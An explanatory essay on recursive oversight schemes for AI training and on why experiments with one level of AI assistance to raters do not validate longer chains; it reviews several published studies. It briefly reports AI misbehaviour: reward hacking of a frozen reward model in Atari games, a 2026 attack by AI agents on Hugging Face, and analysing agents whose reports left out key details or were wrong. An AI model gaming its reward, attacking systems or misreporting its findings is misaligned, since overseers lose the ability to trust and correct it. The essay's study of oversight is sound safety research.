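# Why one level of AI assistance to raters does not validate iterated recursive oversight

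## How recursive oversight is meant to work

Recursive oversight is a family of proposals for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge by themselves. People train a first model on work they can check unaided, use it to help them check the work of a second model, use the second to help them check the work of a third, and so on. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the main versions in 2018, and surveys of the wider field, called scalable oversight, still use the schemes from those papers to categorize its methods.

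The proposals respond to a weakness in how developers now train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater, a person who judges outputs to produce training data, picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score r. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the usual form, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, so equal scores give 50% and a much higher score for y₁ gives close to 100%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly.

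This procedure measures only which answer raters prefer, not whether the answer is good, so the reward model learns the mistakes raters make consistently along with everything they get right.

Raters will make such mistakes on a lot of valuable work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that a person may fail to judge an outcome because it is very technical (machine code) or very complex (a corporate network), or because its effects arrive late (a new gene in an ecosystem). In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe such tasks as beyond human scale and give the design of a city's transit system as an example. Planners could in principle wait to see which designs work, but each data point would take about ten years. The common fallback is a measurable proxy such as user-reported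 satisfaction, but a model that optimises this hard enough may manipulate users into giving high ratings. Better models have not removed the problem, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still describes the central challenge as getting a reliable reward signal when human supervision is scarce, limited, or less capable than the system it supervises.

### Recursive reward modelling

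Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They admit exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, though they think the assumption holds again once the user also asks for an explanation. Where it holds, a person can train a model to do things that the person could not do, as long as the person can evaluate the outcomes unaided. Recursion is meant to extend this training to tasks whose outcomes an unaided person cannot evaluate.

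The procedure trains a series of agents, A(1), A(2) and so on:

1. Users judge the outputs of A(1) without help. Developers fit a reward model to those judgements and train A(1) to score well on it.
2. A(1) assists the users while they judge the outputs of A(2). Developers fit a reward model to these assisted judgements and train A(2) on that.
3. A(2) assists with the judging of A(3), and in general A(k−1) assists with the judging of A(k).

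Step 1 is ordinary RLHF, which is why *AI Alignment* can describe RLHF as recursive reward modelling "without deep recursive modeling". The survey numbers its agents from zero, so its A₀ is A(1) here. A model that assists the user is called a helper. It can summarize a large amount of data, provide background information, interpret what is going on inside the new agent, or solve a sub-problem that the user has split off.

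The example in the 2018 paper is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Training it directly on human feedback would be slow and expensive, because someone would have to read each novel in full to score it. Instead, a helper summarises the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose, and the user scores the novel using this information. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. The developers train the helper by reward modelling too.

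Leike and colleagues do not number the levels in this example, but they could be numbered as follows. Suppose A(1) summarises single chapters, which a rater can check by reading the chapter. A(2) summarises whole plots, and raters check its summaries against A(1)'s chapter summaries without reading the book. A(3) writes novels, and raters judge those from A(2)'s plot summaries. The raters' verdict on a novel therefore depends on A(2), and their earlier verdict on A(2) depended on A(1). If A(1) tends to leave out minor characters, raters at the later levels would be poorly placed to notice.

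Users have to divide up the evaluation so that each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task of the agent under evaluation. Otherwise there is no reason to expect the helper to be ready first. The parts also have to cover the whole evaluation. If none of them covers, say, whether the novel plagiarises another one, the new agent's reward doesn't depend on plagiarism, so the agent may or may not plagiarise. Leike and colleagues hope to handle the division recursively too, by having A(2) propose a way to split up the evaluation and A(1) point out what the proposal omits.

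As k grows, more of the evaluation shifts from the user to the helpers. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which every manager only has to evaluate their own reports, and they expect users to hand over details once they trust the automated systems to handle them competently. They say they describe training the agents one after another mainly for conceptual clarity. In practice, it might make more sense to train all the agents jointly, and the agents might share parameters or even be copies of a single agent. That would save effort, and the helper would then have a great deal in common with the model it helps to judge.

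### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues reach a similar structure from a different starting point. Their scheme has a human expert H and a model X that answers questions. H can call on several copies of X, and together they form a system called Amplify(X). To answer a hard question, H asks the copies subquestions one at a time, then combines their answers into a final answer. X learns to predict the answers that Amplify(X) gives. As X improves, H can do more with the copies, so Amplify(X) improves too, and the loop repeats.

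At first X answers at random and its copies are useless, so Amplify(X) amounts to H working alone. X learns to reproduce the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple pieces for the copies to answer, and X learns those answers next. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would have produced. It may not work the way such a team would, because X is trained only to map questions to answers, not to reproduce the decomposition.

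Two features of the loop matter for whether it can be trusted over many rounds. One is that human effort is expensive, so Christiano and colleagues train a further model, H′, to imitate the way H picks subquestions and combines the answers. H′ then takes H's place in generating X's training data, while H keeps supplying fresh examples for H′ to learn from. Most of what X learns from therefore comes out of two learned models working together. The other is that the loop contains no ground truth, that is, no correct answer known independently of the people and models involved. What counts as a good answer is implicit in how H chooses to combine the pieces. (The 2018 experiments did have known answers to compare against, but only because they used toy algorithmic problems with a hand-written program in the role of H.)

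The key assumption is that H can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy does alone. The collaboration can be very wasteful and still meet this requirement. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, X still has something better than itself to learn from. For the transit system, copies of X could separately estimate the costs, likely usage and risks of two designs, and H would decide how to weigh these against each other. That weighing involves value judgements, and the hope is that X learns them along with the competence.

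Recursive reward modelling is closely related to amplification, and Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats it as amplification with a different training step. In his notation, Amp(M) is a human with access to model M; the evaluator of model M₂ is Amp(M₁), and the evaluator of M₁ is Amp(M₀). The schemes differ in what the human contributes. In the 2018 form of amplification, the human and the copies produce an answer for X to imitate, whereas in recursive reward modelling they only have to evaluate the new agent's answer.

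Hubinger thinks this difference makes the reward-modelling version more useful but also harder to vouch for. In the theoretical limit, the imitating version becomes a huge tree of humans consulting one another, and one can at least form a picture of what that tree would do. The reward-modelling version puts optimised models between the humans at every branch, and these models can find ideas that no human would have had.

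### Three meanings of depth

The third scheme from 2018 is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Each model trains to win, and the hope is that honesty will be the winning strategy, because lying in this game should be harder than refuting a lie. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is still premature to rank debate against recursive reward modelling for agents in real use.

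The three 2018 papers do not all mean the same thing by "depth", which causes a fair amount of confusion about what an experiment has tested.

Depth can mean the number of training rounds, which is the k in A(k). The model trained in one round becomes the helper for the next, so each helper has itself learned from assisted judgements.

It can also mean layers of task decomposition. For example, comparing two transit designs splits into comparing their usefulness and comparing their cost. Usefulness splits into likely usage and several other factors, and likely usage splits into measuring current usage and extrapolating the trend. A person could work through all three layers with a single fixed model. Christiano and colleagues use "recursion depth" in this sense. In their system, though, layers and rounds tend to rise together because each iteration performs only one step of decomposition,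 so X must learn the answers at one layer before it can help with the layer above.

Finally, depth can mean turns of critique or argument. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters discuss where somebody should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. This debate has four turns, but both debaters could be the same network with the same weights.

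The counts can differ widely on a single question. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can compare any two destinations, a debate of two turns is enough to find the best one, because any answer short of the best loses to a better suggestion. Decomposition into pairwise comparisons needs a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations, so about ten for a thousand of them. Neither figure tells you how many rounds of training lie behind the models. (It does not help that Leike and colleagues compare levels of training to alternating quantifiers in logic, while Irving and colleagues make the same comparison for turns of argument.)

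Whether recursive oversight works is a question about rounds of training, so "level" here means one round. One level of assistance means stopping at k = 2. For example, a helper A(1), trained on unaided human feedback, might write a critique explaining what is wrong with another model's output, which a rater reads before giving a verdict. The experimenters may then train A(2) on those verdicts, but A(2) never helps anyone judge A(3). A ten-turn debate or an elaborate decomposition still counts as one level if the helper behind it learned only from unaided feedback.

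### The induction claim

The case for continuing past k = 2 rests on an analogy with proof by induction on the natural numbers. Leike and colleagues write that if error accumulation can be bounded and reward modelling yields aligned agents, by which they mean agents that behave as their users intend, then one can argue that the whole hierarchy is aligned.

A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for 1 (the base case) and that whenever it holds for one positive whole number, it also holds for the next (the inductive step). Together these show that it holds for every positive whole number. In recursive oversight, the base case is that A(1) is aligned, and the inductive step is that an aligned A(k−1) helps users judge well enough for A(k) to be aligned too.

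The condition about bounded error is needed because alignment comes in degrees. A statement in arithmetic is either true or false, and an inductive step preserves its truth however many times it is repeated. Leike and colleagues assume only that models can learn a user's intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy. So A(1) will be slightly off, and its help will make the judgements of A(2) slightly off too. For the induction to hold, the error must stay under the same acceptable limit at every level k.

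The other condition, that reward modelling yields aligned agents, is also hard to meet. An agent can sometimes raise its reward by exploiting flaws in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. Leike and colleagues call overcoming it in practice arguably one of the biggest open questions about their approach. They reproduce a result from Atari games in which a new agent was trained against a frozen reward model, and its performance according to that model kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. Their main remedy is to keep collecting human feedback during training, so that users can spot the exploit and correct it. But at the higher levels, a user can only spot the exploit with the help of A(k−1). The two conditions are therefore less separate than the sentence makes them look, since an error in the helper can let the next agent's reward hacking go unnoticed.

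Leike and colleagues do not claim to have met either condition, and they warn that the whole research direction might not succeed. They call error accumulation an important open question. Mistakes in A(k−1) might lead to larger mistakes in A(k), or it might be possible to design the training to dampen small mistakes, for instance by using ensembles of agents or by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. *AI Alignment* describes the assumption that errors do not keep accumulating as crucial to iterated amplification, and finds the same difficulty in recursive reward modelling and debate.

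## What experiments with one level of assistance have measured

Since 2022, several groups have had people do the assisted judging in the second step of recursive reward modelling, and have measured whether the people's judgements improved.

How much such an experiment shows about a longer chain depends on who received the help, who judged the helper during its training, what ground truth the researchers had, and whether anyone trained another model on the results. Ground truth matters a great deal because help can make raters more critical or more confident without making them more accurate.

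### Critiques and planted flaws

An early experiment came from OpenAI. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model both to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to write critiques of such summaries. In one of their examples, the narrator of a story admires a quiet, hard-working king, and the summary describes the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique objects that the setting is a video game. (The king is Steve from Minecraft.)

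People judged this helper directly. Raters wrote example critiques for the model to imitate, and later marked whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful, so it could also learn to predict those marks. Training took several rounds, but the later rounds added new kinds of task, so they aren't levels of recursion.

In the main experiment, raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone. Others saw eight critiques from the model, each with a predicted helpfulness score, and could copy any of them into their own list with a click. The aided raters listed about 50% more flaws. They found something to criticise in 78% of the summaries that the model had written, compared with 54% for unaided raters, and scored those summaries lower on average (4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6).

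A rater who accepts bad critiques will also list more flaws. To check for this, Saunders and colleagues had people write some deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Aided raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for unaided raters. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques from aided raters to be valid, and 73% of those from unaided raters. The assistance therefore seems to have helped raters find more real flaws without making them much more likely to accept bad critiques.

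That is a real improvement in judgement, though aided raters still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The ordinary summaries had no ground truth, and raters agreed with one another only about 75% of the time when ranking critiques by helpfulness. The task also wasn't very hard. It took people up to about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues caution that positive results on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones.

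They also looked at flaws that a model can detect but does not put into words. They sampled two answers from a model and chose between them either by the model's own score for whether each answer contained a flaw, or by having the model write a critique of each answer and asking people how severe the problem was. For summaries, choosing by the score gave better answers, and the advantage stayed about the same as models got larger. Results were mixed on four artificial tasks with known answers, where the critiques did better for six-digit addition and reading comprehension and the score did better for logic puzzles. The summary result suggests that some of what a helper can detect never reaches the rater, although the score may also have drawn on cues such as writing style, which would not be much use in a critique.

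Hidden flaws played a much larger part in OpenAI's next study of critiques, which moved from summaries to computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer and attaches comments to the lines it finds faulty. They trained it with RLHF, using contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's outputs. This raises an awkward problem, because a contractor who cannot see the bug in a program cannot easily tell which of two critiques is right about it. Their solution was to have the contractors put the bugs in:

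1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT has written, and describes it as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic model on the altered code and checks that it misses the bug at least once in three attempts. (The researchers did not enforce this strictly.)
3. The same contractor, who knows exactly what is wrong, ranks several critiques of the code.
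4. The researchers fit a reward model to these rankings and train the critic to score well on it.

The planted bugs seem to have been important. Critics trained only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code did far worse, although GPT-4 rather than people scored them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors agree less about which critique is better when they have no known bug to refer to, and that this makes the reward model worse. If that's right, CriticGPT's quality depended on people already knowing about a bug because they had inserted it themselves.

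Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. The naturally occurring errors were ones that ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had already spotted, so the 63% result doesn't cover errors that people overlook, which is where they most need a helper.

Both figures compare a model's critiques with a person's. The researchers also tested the two together by giving some contractors CriticGPT's comments as a starting draft. These contractors wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT produced alone. But their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so people contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

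In the study, contractors used critiques to review answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". They found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% when a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique. However, the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, including every answer that a second rater would have marked down without a critique. Those answers are 6% of the total, so they would make up 24% of the flagged group even if the critiques changed nobody's judgement. The result is therefore good evidence that CriticGPT can pick out answers that deserve another look, but weaker evidence of how much its critiques improve a rater's judgement of a given answer.

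### Can an aided person beat the helper?

Planted flaws give researchers ground truth about particular defects. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to get ground truth for a whole task, which she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model, without asking the experts or reading anything they have written. The experts are involved only at the end, when they mark the results. The ordinary participants are in the same position as future raters of very capable models, except that experts can check whether they succeeded.

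In Cotra's version, participants could train the model as well as question it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simpler version, run at Anthropic, in which participants could only chat with a fixed model and an answer key replaced the experts. The model was a general chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects from the MMLU benchmark. The other answered questions from the QuALITY benchmark about short stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

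| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model were more accurate than either the model alone or the same people working alone. This is the result one would hope for, because a rater who only matches the model adds nothing to it. But the experiment was small, with five participants per task, and the researchers excluded one person from each group who did so well alone that they hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues point out that real oversight doesn't provide this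 feedback, though accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. Participants were also overconfident. On exam questions where the group's vote carried the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

The participants may have done so well because they became good at spotting the model's mistakes, which is the skill that oversight needs. Or they may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If the person and the model can answer different questions, this second strategy will do better than either one alone, even if the person can't evaluate the model at all.

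Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found some support for the second explanation. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. This is not what one would expect if questioning the model produced most of the gain, but it doesn't prove that questioning was useless, because longer conversations probably went with harder questions. The reanalysis does not explain the gain on the reading task, where people could check the model's claims against the story.

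Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which participants knew little that the model did not. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or Lojban, an artificial language. The model's answer was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always agreed with it would score 75% on average.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55%, barely above guessing, to 71%, but this was still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them had first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. This group scored 73%, against 69% for the rest. The difference was not significant in the planned analysis, though the group that read the arguments did better on questions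 where the model was wrong.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw a written answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had generated to help check its answer. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so the list may have wasted people's time. A separate group of ten people who used no AI also got 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

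After researching online for 20 minutes, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who would earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. For example, a participant who finds that one of the model's claims is true may take this as support for its conclusion. The study had no randomised group that did the same research without first seeing the model's answer, so some of the effect may come from misleading search results. Either way, extra time and access to outside sources did not make the raters a reliable check on the model.

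It is unclear how far these results generalise, since the protocols were simple and the freelancers may not have been especially motivated. But they are consistent with a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI system, and worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. Recursive oversight needs assistance to work in the second situation, because a helper is meant to do things that the rater cannot.

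### How much of the helper's output to show

If people add most where they are better than the helper, one option is to give them only those cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with a task raters already do, checking whether individual sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's chatbot, are factually accurate. The study used 1,918 sentences. The ground truth for each was the majority label from three raters in a separate pool, whom the company had trained in fact-checking.

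The helper was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with access to a search engine. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence on each, selected quotes, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict. It learned to do this from demonstrations people wrote, and the same people ranked its outputs to train a reward model. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining outputs that gave that verdict as the helper's confidence.

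By itself the helper was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes among them 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the helper's confidence was 62% or lower, it got only 60.5% right, while the raters' majority vote got 71.3%. Taking the helper's verdict on the other sentences and the raters' verdict on these 280 gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone. (The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.)

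They then tested whether help improved the raters' performance on the 280 difficult sentences. One group worked unaided and nine saw different parts of the helper's output, with about 70 participants in each group. Some saw only search results, some also saw the selected quotes, and others saw combinations of the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. One group saw two complete outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a one-turn debate. Only the group with search results and quotes did significantly better than the unaided group, with 73.3% correct compared with 67.3%.

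Raters who saw the helper's evidence, reasoning and verdict, but no confidence score, did little better overall than unaided raters, even though the advice was often correct. They gained about 15 points of accuracy on the sentences the helper got right and lost about 16 on those it got wrong. Where the helper was right, their accuracy was 86%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. Where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, who scored 61.5%. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they scored roughly 45% on those sentences. Jain and colleagues say that raters over-rely on a helper when its mistakes make them do worse than they would have done alone, and under-rely on it when they still go wrong although the helper was right.

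With just the search results and quotes, raters scored 79.3% when the helper was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. They benefited less from the helper's correct conclusions, but its mistakes did not measurably lower their accuracy. Showing the verdict with either the reasoning or the confidence score led to significant over-reliance. When the helper was wrong, raters who saw only the verdict also did somewhat worse than unaided raters, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither search results alone nor the debate made much difference in either direction. Raters may have been ignoring the material in both cases, and the debate had twice as much text as the next longest form of help.

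These results come from one helper and one task, and they also depended on the raters' experience. When the researchers repeated the comparison with people from the same pool who had more practice, unaided accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The search results and quotes no longer gave a significant benefit on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with the verdict and confidence score significantly reduced accuracy.

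This also affects how to read the study's best overall result, 91.3%, which came from combining the helper's confident verdicts with the votes of raters who had search results and quotes. Those raters could have taken part in any of the earlier experiments, while the 89.3% for unaided raters came from the first round. In the later round, the combined figure with more practised unaided raters was 90.3%. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the number of votes per sentence differed, but some of the apparent benefit of assistance probably came from practice. Jain and colleagues mention the same possibility.

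A developer who wants to use such a helper therefore needs to know how good the raters are, how often the helper is wrong on the cases they see, and which parts of its output they see. A measurement made under one combination of these conditions may not hold under another, even with the same helper.

### What happened to the assisted judgements

None of these five studies reports training another model on judgements people made with a helper's assistance, so none completes the second step of recursive reward modelling. The researchers generally acknowledge this. Saunders and colleagues suggested training on assisted evaluations as a possible next step, and then training helpers to help train other helpers, such as "critiquers of critiquers". Later work on recursive self-critiquing takes up this idea. Bowman and colleagues thought that answers from people working with a model could probably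 be used to improve the model, but did not try it.

McAleese and colleagues, who developed CriticGPT, came closest to explaining what these experiments leave out. Ideally, they write, one would run RLHF with and without critiques for the contractors and compare how well the resulting models write code. This was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model. The assumption is reasonable, but they note that it could fail because critiques may remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones. Labels with fewer errors overall could then produce a worse model if the remaining errors were all biased in the same direction.

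The same gap makes it hard to decide what makes a critic good. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false claims, and McAleese and colleagues could adjust their system to favour one or the other. They could not say which balance would be best for training, because they would have had to collect a separate set of assisted labels for each setting. They call critique "only the first step" of recursive reward modelling, and say they don't know when a further step would be appropriate or whether critiques can be used for it effectively.

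Two experiments came close to feeding their results back into a model. The contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT partly tested them against an early version of CriticGPT, so one critic influenced the training data of the next. But the early version only helped make the bugs harder to find, and did not help anyone rank the critiques. In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a transcript of a participant's conversation with the model, told it to imitate the participant's way of questioning, and tested it on 72 new questions. The best transcript raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, but no other participant's came close to a ten-point gain. This was prompting rather than training, and Recchia and colleagues think the best transcript worked mainly by making the model reconsider its first answer.

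It is harder to tell what companies do when they train the models they release. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on real ChatGPT training data, with contractors from the production pool, but McAleese and colleagues do not report whether the corrected ratings were used to train a released model. Jain and colleagues write that people's input is used to train AI raters, and people's judgements to evaluate them, "as is the case today", but do not say how many of Google's ratings come from people with a helper. They also list recursive reward modelling and iterated amplification among the techniques proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. A company could be using a second level internally, and these papers would not show it. The helpers in these studies are also several generations old. Newer ones presumably make fewer mistakes, so raters may find it harder to add anything to them.

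Using an AI rater, which grades outputs in place of a person, is different from assisting a human rater. Jain and colleagues did both. Their system accepted the helper's verdict on about 85% of the sentences without consulting anyone, and people judged the rest. When the AI's verdict becomes the label, the result depends on how accurate the AI is, not on whether its explanations would have helped a person judge better. An AI rater's success is therefore not evidence that assisted human judgement works, and the induction argument for recursive reward modelling relies on such judgement at every level.

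The table summarizes the five studies. In the first two, the helper also shared an origin with the model whose outputs people judged.

| Study | Who received help | Who judged the helper in training | Ground truth | Further model trained on assisted judgements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Raters listing flaws in summaries | Raters, who wrote example critiques and marked the model's | Planted flaws in misleading summaries, none for the others | None reported |
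| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors reviewing code and other answers | Contractors, mostly ranking critiques of code they had altered | Planted bugs, and bugs that an earlier rater had caught | None reported |
| Bowman and colleagues | Non-experts answering exam and reading questions | Raters of a general chat assistant | Answer keys, revealed after each question | None reported |
| Recchia and colleagues | Online workers answering questions on law, medicine and Lojban | Nobody for this task, as the helpers were general OpenAI models | Answer keys, which experts verified for the second experiment | None reported |
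| Jain and colleagues | Online raters checking facts | People who wrote demonstrations and ranked the helper's outputs | Majority view of three trained fact-checkers | None reported |

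## Why success at the first level does not establish the later ones

Suppose that in a one-level experiment, the helper made raters far more accurate and a model trained on their judgements behaved as intended. The researchers would have shown that the recursion works at k = 2, but it would still be unclear how far to trust it at k = 3 or k = 10.

Write S(k) for the inductive step from an aligned A(k−1) to an aligned A(k). The case against relying on one-level evidence then goes like this:

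1. Trusting a chain of K levels requires the base case, that A(1) is aligned, and every step from S(2) to S(K).
2. An experiment with one level of assistance tests only S(2).
3. Several things that S(k) depends on change as k grows, and most of the changes probably make the step harder.
4. So success at S(2) does not establish S(3) or any later step.

Premise 1 describes how induction works. Premise 2 grants more than the published experiments showed, because they measured whether raters judged better, not whether a model trained on their judgements came out aligned. The argument depends most on Premise 3. Without it, the argument would also rule out the generalising from tests that engineers do all the time, since no test covers every future case. The conclusion is only that nobody has shown that the later steps hold, not that they fail.

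The forum post *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* describes the safety argument as somewhat circular, because it infers that a system is safe from the safety of its assistant. The argument is strictly an induction, since the chain of assistants ends at A(1), which people judged unaided. But the post also points out that nobody has solved the problem of building a safe assistant, so the induction has no base case yet. One-level experiments don't supply one, because they measure whether a helper's critiques or evidence are useful on some task, and a helper could write useful critiques of summaries without being aligned in general.

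### What changes as k grows

The recursion gives each agent a broader and harder task than its helper had, so people can check the most for themselves at k = 2. That is also the only step whose helper, A(1), learned from unaided people. The contractors who ranked CriticGPT's critiques even knew where the bug was, because they had inserted it. At k = 3 the helper is A(2), which learned from judgements that A(1) had influenced. If A(1) led raters to treat some kind of flaw as harmless, A(2) may have learned not to mention it, and the raters at k = 3 would get no warning. An experiment at k = 2 cannot detect this, however many raters it has, because its helper was not trained on assisted judgements. Whether such errors grow or shrink depends on how much of each one carries over to the next level.

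People also do a smaller share of the checking at higher levels. Contractors could remove CriticGPT's false alarms because they read every comment. But users at higher levels leave more of the detail to the helpers, so they correct fewer of the helpers' mistakes.

Something similar has already happened outside the laboratory, in a 2026 investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation covered over a thousand very long transcripts from agents that had run for several days. Ryan Greenblatt, the main person analysing them, writes in a post on *ryan greenblatt's shortform* that nobody could understand what had happened without relying heavily on AI tools. The agents that did the analysis were about as capable as the agents under investigation, but their reports often left out key details, or were wrong, overconfident or very hard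 to follow. This is only one case, and the analysing agents had not been trained by recursive reward modelling, but it shows how little a person may be able to check when there is this much material, even with help from agents about as capable as the ones being examined.

Ground truth also becomes unavailable as tasks get harder. Every experiment with one level of assistance needed an answer key, a planted flaw or a panel of trained judges to determine whether the help had worked. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* points out that AI progress lets models attempt harder tasks but does not extend the range of tasks that people can reliably evaluate. Beyond that range, researchers can still run the procedure, but they can no longer score it in the same way. They can plant flaws in a very complex output, but only flaws that a person can think of. Leike and colleagues suggest that real-world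 outcomes could provide feedback on how to divide up an evaluation. That would work for some tasks, but not for those whose outcomes arrive too late, like the transit system.

The range of tasks is another problem. Leike and colleagues warn that machine-learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they were trained on, and say they don't know what a principled solution would be. The available options are to widen the training data or to have the model recognise unfamiliar cases and hand them to a person. In a recursion, the second option brings back the original difficulty, because the unfamiliar cases at level k are often the ones the person can't judge. Training all the agents jointly, as Leike and colleagues propose, should help keep each helper's training relevant to the outputs it must examine, but it doesn't establish whether a result about short summaries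 carries over to corporate networks.

The evaluation must also remain complete at later levels. In most one-level experiments there was little to omit, because the rater answered a single question, such as whether a sentence was accurate. The 2018 paper gives an example with more to cover, in which one agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and a second agent reviews it. The reviewer checks that the experiments were done correctly and that the paper is clear, interesting, novel and faithful to the results. These checks leave out whether the experiments were safe to run, although the list looks complete. A person can probably spot this gap, because most people know roughly what research involves. At a higher level, a gap that both the person and the helpers missed would not show up in the scores.

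S(3) could turn out easier than S(2) on some tasks, because a more capable helper can search more widely for situations in which the next model misbehaves, and developers can then train on those situations. But a test at one value of k can't show how the step varies with k.

### "There is" and "for all"

Leike and colleagues compare levels of recursion to the logical quantifiers "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). With this comparison, we can say more exactly how much k = 2 covers.

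For example, a city may want a bus timetable that stays within its budget. The claim that such a timetable x exists has the form ∃x φ(x), where φ is the test that a person applies. An agent proposes a timetable and the person adds up its cost, which is ordinary reward modelling with no helper.

The city also wants a timetable that still gets everyone home if any one bus breaks down. This has the form ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where y is a breakdown. The person can't check every possible breakdown, so A(1) learns to find damaging ones while A(2) learns to propose timetables. The person only has to check whether the breakdown A(1) found would strand anybody. In a forum reply collected in *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, Jan Leike gives a similar example in which one agent proposes a plan and its helper proposes the largest weakness in it.

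If the city also has spare buses, it needs a timetable x such that for every breakdown y there is a diversion z that gets everyone home, or ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z). When A(1) reports a damaging breakdown, the person can no longer tell whether the timetable has failed, because a diversion using the spare buses might still get everyone home. Another agent has to look for that diversion, so A(1) must now learn to find diversions, A(2) to find breakdowns and A(3) to write timetables.

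Recursion to depth k can target problems with k alternating quantifiers. One level of assistance covers two quantifiers, and adding raters or using a larger model doesn't change this. Complexity theorists generally believe, but have not proved, that each extra alternation allows problems that fewer alternations cannot express, even when every x, y and z is short and φ is quick to check. If so, going from k = 2 to k = 3 adds new kinds of problems, not just longer ones.

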